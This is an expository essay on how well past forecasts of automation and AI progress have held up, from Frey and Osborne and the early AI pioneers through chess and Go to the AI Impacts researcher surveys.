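Occupations with similar ratings got similar scores. A score of zero gives a 50% probability of automation, and a score of about 1.32 gives 79%, the figure for truck driving. Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk and added up the jobs in those occupations, which came to 47% of US jobs.

The classifier makes Frey and Osborne's estimate look more like a measurement than it was. They checked it by testing whether it could predict labels they had hidden, but success only shows that the experts had been consistent. If the whole workshop was wrong about creative work, the classifier would have repeated the mistake across hundreds of occupations. The total also depends on the 70% threshold, since it includes every truck driver at a 79% probability of automation but would have included none at 69%.

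The main criticism was that jobs are bundles of tasks. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and most jobs contain many. Suppose a job has ten tasks and a machine has a 90% chance of being able to do each. If the chances are independent, the chance that it can do the whole job is only about 35% ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). In a 2016 study for the OECD, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers did, which varies a lot within an occupation. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

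Frey and Osborne answered that they had already considered tasks, since the workshop participants were supposed to call an occupation automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks. They also said they were estimating what technology could do, and that wages, regulation and public resistance would affect how many jobs disappeared. That is fair, and people who quoted the 47% as a forecast of unemployment had misread it. But if the test was whether machines could do the whole job, the 79% chance for trucking looks much too high, because truckers do much besides driving.

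Language models have undermined the ranking. Frey and Osborne expected low-paid work to be the most exposed to automation. The White House's economic advisers used their figures to calculate an 83% chance of automation for jobs paying under $20 an hour and 4% for those paying over $40. Frey and Osborne's estimates were below 1% for physicians and about 4% for lawyers. Yet software is now good at diagnosing difficult cases and drafting briefs, while people still do some simple manual tasks, such as closing car doors for Waymo.

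The bottleneck in manipulation has held up much better than the one in creative intelligence. Doctors and lawyers, like truck drivers, may still keep their jobs because they do many other things. A critic who uses this argument against the 79% figure for trucking can't treat one impressive diagnosis study as proof that the figure for physicians was wrong. But the study does undermine the assumption that well-paid mental work would be the last kind machines could do.

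### What happened to the jobs

Levy and Murnane predicted changes in employment better than they predicted what computers could do. They expected work that follows rules to shrink, and it did. Sales, office work, production and machine operation together made up 60% of American employment in 1979, 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. Their share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year before 2007 and 0.6 afterwards. Middle-paying work also shrank in all 16 European countries that economists compared between 1993 and 2010, so American policy can't be the only cause.

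They deserve only partial credit for this, because their own 2003 data showed that much of the decline had happened before the book came out. It was sensible to predict that the trend would continue. Computers were also only one cause of the decline. Chinese imports sharply cut American factory employment after 2000, and the fall from 2007 to 2012 coincided partly with a severe recession.

As the economists expected, professional, technical and managerial jobs grew as a share of American employment, by more than three percentage points per decade between 1980 and 2010. Growth slowed after 2000, but probably not because computers had started replacing professionals, at least up to early 2014. Companies would have been spending more on computers if that were happening, and investment in computing equipment and software was only 3.5% of GDP in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. These figures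 all predate capable language models, so they can't show whether professional work will keep growing now that machines can do more of it.

Truck driving also survived, even though software can now make the left turn Levy and Murnane thought so hard to program. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers in 2005 and about 2 million in 2023. So far, the 2004 book's view of trucking has been a better guide to choosing a career than Frey and Osborne's 79% estimate, though their twenty-year period runs until about 2033.

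## How had earlier experts fared, from the 1950s to the game of Go?

Autor, Levy and Murnane took their idea of what machines could not do from computer scientists, and it proved too pessimistic. Half a century earlier, the founders of AI research had made much bolder forecasts, most of which proved too optimistic.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. He and his colleague Allen Newell had written the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They argued that computers would soon handle problems with vague goals and no known procedure, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, and they made four predictions for the next ten years.

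| Prediction | Position in 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | The best program played like an average tournament player | 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | No important one | 1996 at the earliest |
| A computer writes music that critics think has considerable aesthetic value | Depends on the critics | Unclear |
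| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs | Very few were | It hasn't |

Simon and Newell's evidence was a handful of programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the list, which includes a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played decent checkers, and their own program for proving theorems in logic. Simon warned the audience that such examples were "still very few", but this did not affect the dates he predicted.

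It is hard to say when the theorem prediction came true because people disagree about which theorems are important. In 1966 a program found a new lemma about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, with a mathematician's guidance. Thirty years later a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that some very good mathematicians had failed to solve, though a person had posed the question.

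The music prediction is even harder to judge, because it is unclear how many critics had to approve. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. If one judge was enough, the prediction had nearly come true before he made it, but people could still argue today about whether critics generally agree.

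Conversable Economist ends its quotation of the prediction about psychology at "qualitative statements". That version would be almost certain to come true, since most psychological theories are qualitative statements of some kind. The published sentence goes on to specify statements about the characteristics of computer programs. Psychologists did start to describe the mind as something that processes information, and some wrote their theories as programs, but most never did.

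The mathematician Richard Bellman objected straight away. In a *Letter to the Editor* (Bellman, 1958), he offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in another *Letter to the Editor*, saying he had accused them of being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge. When a philosopher asked Simon about the chess prediction forty years later, Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That assessment is far too kind. Simon and Newell deserve some credit for being right about the direction of progress, but they had predicted success at chess within ten years, and it took forty.

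### Any work a man can do

Simon claimed in 1960, and again in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, so writers give the deadline as either 1980 or 1985. He was wrong by either date. The passage after the claim, which Muehlhauser reprints, has held up much better. In it, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve dealing with rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in services where people meet face to face. Autor and colleagues wrote something similar about nonroutine work four decades later.

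In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation and that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his forecast came due between 1992 and 1997, when no program could hold a sensible conversation or reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. By 1982 he had changed his mind and was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage (2001).

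The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he expected machines to start designing better machines in 1978, with explosive results for science. By 1970 he put the arrival of a machine far more intelligent than any person at about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970, his estimate of the time remaining had therefore grown from 16 years to about 24.

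Other experts of the time were more cautious. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said there that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, although Shannon correctly did not expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within the next decade or two. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

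Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject in the 1960s and mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He is guessing with hindsight, but his guess suggests that the information for a better forecast was available.

### What Hubert Dreyfus argued

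The most famous sceptic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, argued that people process information in three ways that programs did not:

- Fringe consciousness is awareness of things a person isn't focusing on. A chess master uses it to home in on a promising part of the board without checking every move.
- Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what happens to be there.
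- Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to understand a sentence with several possible meanings by using the context, without first ruling the others out.

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas. The first two, which included simple games like noughts and crosses, needed none of these abilities, so people could program them. Chess and Go belonged to the third area, and understanding ordinary language to the fourth. He wrote that significant progress in these two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

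In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that programs could not yet play even amateur chess, and that one of them had lost to a ten-year-old. This was a fair description of the programs he knew about. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and AI researchers were delighted. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack” (1967) annotated* goes through the game. People often say Dreyfus predicted that no computer would ever play good chess, turning his description into a prediction about all time, much as happened with Levy and Murnane's remark about the left turn. But the critics had exaggerated a real claim, because Dreyfus had said that serious progress in chess needed a different kind of computer, and Mac Hack ran on an ordinary one.

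Some of Dreyfus's other claims were bad. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a long rebuttal by one of Minsky's colleagues, makes fun of Dreyfus's argument that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. By the late 1980s, an engineer at Bell Labs had built a robot that played ping-pong.

Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods was much better. Hand-written rules did run into serious trouble with ambiguous language, recognising objects and knowing which facts are relevant. Muehlhauser, who expected to find the report weak, concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) developed the argument further. A rule needs other rules to specify when it applies, and Dreyfus thought people avoid this endless chain because they have bodies, needs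 and a place in a human world.

Language models can resolve the kind of ambiguity Dreyfus described without any of these. In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work out that in "the box was in the pen", "pen" means a child's playpen, because it would need to know how big boxes and pens are. A model trained on enough text learns that sort of information from which words appear together. Nobody writes a rule for "pen", so Dreyfus was right that written rules would not solve the problem.

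Dreyfus was wrong to conclude that a digital computer couldn't do it. A neural network has no written rules about language or chess, but calculating its output is ordinary arithmetic, which any digital computer can do. Levy and Murnane left a similar gap in their argument when they inferred that driving would be hard to program because people can't state its rules. Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s. Read that way, his claim holds up well, but it applies only to that method and implies nothing about what computers would eventually do.

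Dreyfus later took neural networks seriously. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), written with his brother Stuart, treated them as an approach that had rivaled hand-coded symbols since the early 1950s. The brothers still thought neural networks had a very long way to go, because human understanding depends on a whole organism living in a culture.

### Chess: forty years of steady improvement

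Many early researchers thought a machine that played great chess would have to contain the core of human intelligence. Newell and Simon therefore tried to imitate how strong players think. The program they wrote with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s needed more than an hour per move, according to Dr. Dobb's.

In August 1968 the Scottish chess champion David Levy (no relation to Frank Levy) beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a program would beat David Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, half of it with McCarthy and half with Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. Others joined the bet later, and the total rose to £1,250. In 1978 David Levy won the deciding match against Chess 4.7, the best program of the day, with three wins, a draw and a loss.

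David Levy won the bet, but he underestimated later chess programs. In 1976 he had speculated that no program would become an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1988 a program called Deep Thought was beating grandmasters, and in 1989 it beat Levy, himself an International Master, 4–0.

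Others also made wrong predictions about chess. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might be too bored with chess to play it. In 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way". The computer Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

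Anyone who plotted the ratings of chess programs would have made better predictions than the experts did. Chess players have numerical ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. The ratings for programs are approximate.

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1500 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2000 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2250 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2550 |

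Between 1967 and 1983 the best chess program gained 750 rating points, or about 47 a year. Anatoly Karpov, the world champion in 1983, was rated about 2700. At that rate, programs would have improved from Belle's 2250 to Karpov's rating by 1993, and to Kasparov's later rating of about 2800 by 1995. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, after losing to him the year before. A forecaster who extended this trend in 1983 would therefore have been two to four years early on an event fourteen years away, which is excellent by the standards of this field.

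The line was straight for a reason that people could work out at the time. A chess program considers each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then scores the final positions with a formula based mainly on the pieces left. It chooses the move with the best result against the best replies. There are about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead $d$ moves, counting both sides' moves, means examining about $35^d$ positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips a line of play as soon as one reply shows it to be bad. In the best case, this cuts the number to roughly

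$$35^{d/2} = (\sqrt{35})^{d} \approx 5.9^{d}$$

Looking one move further ahead in chess takes about six times as much computing. If computers double in speed every two years, a sixfold increase takes about five years. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs, played versions of his program that looked different distances ahead against each other, and found that each extra move added around 200 rating points. As long as hardware kept improving at that rate, a forecaster could expect a gain of about 40 points a year, even without special-purpose chips or better programming.

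Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, vastly more than any person could. IBM's engineers relied on this search instead of giving the machine general intelligence or the fringe consciousness that Dreyfus described.

### Go: a forecast of a hundred years, then one of ten

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, maybe longer. Hut was a keen player, and his prediction was more sensible than it now sounds. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so even with perfect pruning, each extra move of lookahead takes about 16 times as much computing. If computing power doubled every two years, each extra move would take eight years of progress, and a century would add only a dozen. It was also unclear how much the extra lookahead would help. Counting pieces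 gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but a group of Go stones may be strong or already lost depending on the rest of the board, and nobody had a good formula for telling which.

The hundred-year prediction was based on the assumption that programmers would keep using the chess method. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, building on earlier experiments, found a much better one for his program Crazy Stone. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end thousands of times with more or less random moves and counts the wins. It plays to the end because it is easy to see who has won a finished game. The moves are bad, but both sides play equally badly, so the side with the better position tends to win more often. The program builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its random games on the moves that have done best so far.

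The estimates are noisy. If the true share of wins is $p$, the typical error after $n$ random games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a position that wins half the time, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 0.5 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many games. Playing more games does not remove the bias that arises when a position is good only if a player finds one difficult move.

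Go programs improved rapidly for a while. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number of stones a program needs to beat a professional is a rough measure of its strength. Programs needed nine in August 2008 and four in March 2012. If that trend had continued, they would have needed no extra stones, making it an even game, by early 2015. But they still needed four in 2013 and in March 2014, when Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda. Extending the trend from 2008 to 2014 gives an even game in late 2018, while a trend based only on the last three results would never reach one. The opponents also differed in strength, so these estimates are much less reliable than the ones for chess.

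In 1997 the computer scientist John Tromp, a good amateur Go player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. Days before the deadline, he won the match 4–0. He lost a rematch to a different program 3–1 in January 2012, about a year after the deadline.

In 2014 Coulom told *Wired* that it might take another ten years for a program to beat a top professional without extra stones, though he added that he did not like making predictions. His guess was reasonable because results had stalled, and he was probably the person best placed to make it, but it was about eight years too late. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, although Lee had expected to lose one game at most.

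What had changed was the way of judging a position. AlphaGo still played games out to the end, but it gave equal weight to the network that had learned from self-play to predict the winner. It scored each position it reached in its search with

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}v + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

where $v$ is the network's estimate and $z$ is the result of one fast game played out to the end. The network could recognise a lost group that quick, careless play would often misjudge. AlphaGo Zero later dropped the played-out games altogether and relied on learned judgement. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. This is much closer to the human ability to home in on a few good moves, and it ran on digital computers.

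Some warning came in December 2014, when groups at the University of Edinburgh and Google DeepMind each published results from networks that predicted an expert's next move from a Go position. DeepMind's was right 55% of the time. Anyone who repeated Coulom's estimate after that should probably have shortened it. But this warning came only ten months before the games against Fan Hui, whereas the chess ratings had pointed to the mid-1990s for well over a decade. Progress in chess came mostly from extending existing methods, while Go needed two new ideas, and the earlier results gave no indication of when somebody would have them.

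### Predictions of human-level AI

Michie, who lost his bet on chess, also ran the 1972 survey of computer scientists, the first known survey on human-level AI. The answers were more pessimistic than public statements at the time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the survey apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected human-level AI in 30 years had to round up or down. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The 27% who said 20 years or less were clearly wrong. How well the others did depends on whether "adult human level" covers only mental work or also physical work such as plumbing.

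AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains six public predictions from before 1980, and all six gave dates less than 30 years away, the median for the whole collection. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, each of the six would have had an even chance of falling below the median, so the chance of all six doing so would be $0.5^6$, or 1.6%. Michie's survey included about ten times as many people, so although the famous optimists did exist, they did not represent their field.

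*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the largest study of such predictions. Researchers at the institute now called MIRI, which studies risks from advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Armstrong and Sotala then tested whether two popular jokes about AI forecasts were true.

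Armstrong and Sotala tested two jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had given a date within five years of their expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else, and that new predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

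A spreadsheet error invalidated the comparison between experts and others. Grace worked out that the column used for it recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the forecaster was an expert. An expert who gave a reason for a date could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each in both groups, which helps explain why the groups looked alike. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation instead, 54% of the people working specifically on human-level AI had chosen dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside both fields and futurism. The groups are small, and these figures don't show which group was more accurate.

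AI Impacts also rejected the argument from failed predictions, because these should have shorter timelines than the full set even if forecasters never change their habits. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters split evenly between predicting 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three of the 1980 dates have passed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of these failed predictions are 10-year ones, compared with a third of all predictions. If the failed predictions and the full set look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, later forecasters must have been choosing different dates from earlier ones, which undermines the conclusion that they were repeating the same mistake.

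The collection included duplicates and counted the results of some large surveys as single predictions. AI Impacts removed these and other doubtful entries and added some that were missing, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom a single blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A collection drawn from other people might have contained quite different forecasts.

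The tendency to say "about twenty years" is probably real despite these criticisms, at least among people who publish predictions. AI Impacts points out that a reasonable person could keep giving this answer, even though we might expect the estimate to shrink as time passes. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, the chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is $0.966^{20}$, or about 50%, so the median forecast is 20 years. If ten years pass without it and the annual chance is still 3.4%, the median forecast is still 20 years. This would be a sensible way to forecast a breakthrough that gives no warning, but not chess, where the ratings showed the gap closing by almost 50 points a year.

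## How accurate are surveys of AI researchers?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all much larger than Michie's in 1972. Like Michie, the project asked when machines will match people at everything, but it also asked about dozens of narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program. Enough time has passed to check many of the 2016 answers.

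### Who answers, and how

AI Impacts emails every researcher it can reach who has recently published in leading AI venues. It used two conferences at first, and has used five conferences and a journal since 2023. The invitation describes the topic vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, and AI Impacts pays respondents about $50.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
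|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives most of the dates. The last survey's results came out only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them.

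The response rates are low but fairly ordinary for large surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the method, cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which those sent to more than 20,000 people typically got about 10%. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did. The survey's overall forecast was therefore probably a little too late. A more serious gap is that staff at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably under-represented, Portfolio reports, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

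AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half get three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give a probability for each. Either way, each respondent provides three points on a curve showing how the chance of success grows over time.

The surveyors then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, $k$ and $\theta$. If $p_i$ is the probability that goes with $t_i$ years, they choose the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

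$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(p_i - F(t_i;\,k,\theta)\bigr)^2$$

where $F$ is the curve's probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Finally they average all $N$ people's curves,

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j(t)$$

and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through all three of a respondent's answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98%. However, using more flexible curves barely changes the group's result.

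The averaging matters much more. Suppose five of ten researchers are certain that a milestone will arrive in 2040 and the other five are certain of 2140. The average probability that it has arrived is then 50% for the whole century in between. If one person switches from 2140 to 2040, the average in 2040 rises to 60% and the headline date is 2040, while a switch the other way makes it 2140. The real answers about occupations are less extreme, but Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 they form two large groups, one near 0% and one near 100%. So 2116 isn't a date that most researchers believe in.

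### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 narrow tasks, using the median answers of the respondents whom AI Impacts had asked how many years it would be until each task was feasible (Levermore 2023). The survey counted a task as feasible if a top lab with plenty of money could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore checked whether a lab had publicly done the task. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, and he allowed a year for building the system, so he scored what the researchers had expected to be feasible five and a half years after the survey.

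He also had to turn three dates into one probability. If the median answers were 10% after three years and 50% after ten, he counted the forecast as 10%, the last level it had reached. The few forecasts that had not yet reached 10% he rounded up to it. This produces the following sum:

| Probability | Milestones | Met by February 2023 | Total of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
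| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore estimated by eye that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be feasible by then, and he judged that labs had met ten. He also calculated that the score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job.

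The researchers predicted the overall pace well but were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving every milestone a 30% chance would also have scored about 0.21, although choosing 30% would have required knowing in advance roughly how many milestones labs would meet. Levermore tested the ordering by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random, and got 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the researchers had some idea of the order, but less than his test suggests.

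The rounding makes little difference. Drawing straight lines between each milestone's three points and reading off the probability at five and a half years gives a score of 0.22. The verdicts matter much more, since changing one from unmet to met on a milestone given a 10% chance worsens the score by 0.80/32, or 0.025. Levermore thought between 7 and 15 milestones might really have been met. Five more successes among the 10% forecasts would raise the score to 0.34, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

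He could easily have judged some milestones differently. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he judged that machines could not yet write a high-school history essay that earns high grades. He seems generous in counting as met a milestone that required a machine to explain its moves to a layperson's satisfaction in any computer game it plays well.

### The same list in late 2026

The 2016 survey is now ten years old, and by its median answers, 28 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of being reached by now. The table shows a selection, and the full wording of each milestone is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The verdicts up to February 2023 are Levermore's, and some of the later ones are judgement calls too.

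| Milestone | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | On time |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Late, unmet in 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 2021 | Late, apparently still unmet |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2021 | Late, apparently still unmet |
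| Write a history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | About on time |
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | 2026 | At least three years early |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | At least three years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 2026 | Apparently unmet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | About 25 years early |
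| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | About 40 years early for the proofs |

The errors follow a pattern that Levermore noticed in 2023. AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Mathematics has since become the most extreme case. The Putnam verdict is an inference from harder achievements, since a system that settles questions that had stumped professional mathematicians for decades should manage a student contest. The last milestone also requires the machine to choose the theorems, but most of the famous results so far answer questions that people had posed.

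A milestone can count as feasible under the survey's definition even if no public result shows it, and this may be true of StarCraft. Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in 2019, but it got its information through a special interface instead of watching the screen. A well-funded lab could quite possibly meet the full milestone today if it tried.

The researchers' median forecasts gave nine of the 32 milestones at least a 90% chance of being feasible by 2026. With accurate forecasts, about one of the nine would have been missed. If StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry are all still out of reach, at least three were missed, so the researchers were probably overconfident about the tasks they thought easiest.

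The 2016 survey also covered truck driving, in a separate set of questions about whole occupations. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do the job better and more cheaply than people by 2026. Unusually, both halves of the sample agreed. Driverless trucks now carry some freight, but people still do the rest of a trucker's work, so the whole occupation did not become automatable by 2026. The same researchers thought their own occupation, AI researcher, would take 50 years to become automatable.

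### How much the wording changes the answer

The milestones for individual tasks are fairly concrete, but the dates that newspapers quote come from two broader questions, whose answers are much less stable.

The first question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", which means machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The instructions for both are to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the predicted date for full automation should be the same or earlier. It was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

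The contradiction is even starker in the 2016 probabilities. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, but the median chance that they would be able to do every occupation by then was 0.01%, a thousand times lower. Respondents asked for a number of years instead gave 40 for the automation of every task and 50 for the automation of AI researchers' work alone.

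Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. The occupation question comes after questions about surgeons, truck drivers and others, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Respondents might also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or might predict when machines will be adopted, despite the instructions. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, but few researchers can have expected enough disruption to explain a gap of more than half a century.

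Answers also differ greatly depending on whether people are asked for years or for probabilities. In 2023, the people asked for years expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities expected it in 34. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. This is reasonable, but most people who quote the resulting date of 2047 don't know that it is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

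Adamczewski also suggests combining the task and occupation questions. Using medians instead of averages, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, an even chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103, all from the same 2023 answers that produced the widely reported date of 2047. He is not at all sure that medians are better than averages, but his figures show how much the headline date depends on the way analysts combine the answers.

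The predicted dates also move between surveys. The predicted date for AI doing every task moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, to 2047, and another five years earlier by December 2024. A large revision can be reasonable, since forecasters should respond to news, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also invited people from four more venues in 2023, but found that this had little effect on the answers.

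The small change in answers about particular tasks is harder to explain. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers seem to have become much more optimistic about AI in general without changing their minds much about what it would do. Repeated revisions in the same direction also suggest that forecasters are not fully taking in the news, since those who do should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, had already found earlier dates for many milestones than the 2016 survey.

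### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest known miss concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by 2024 mathematicians had solved only one. The 2023 survey asked when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", giving one of these as the example. The answer was 27 years, or 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks. AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from year to year. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the predicted date in December 2024 was about 2054.

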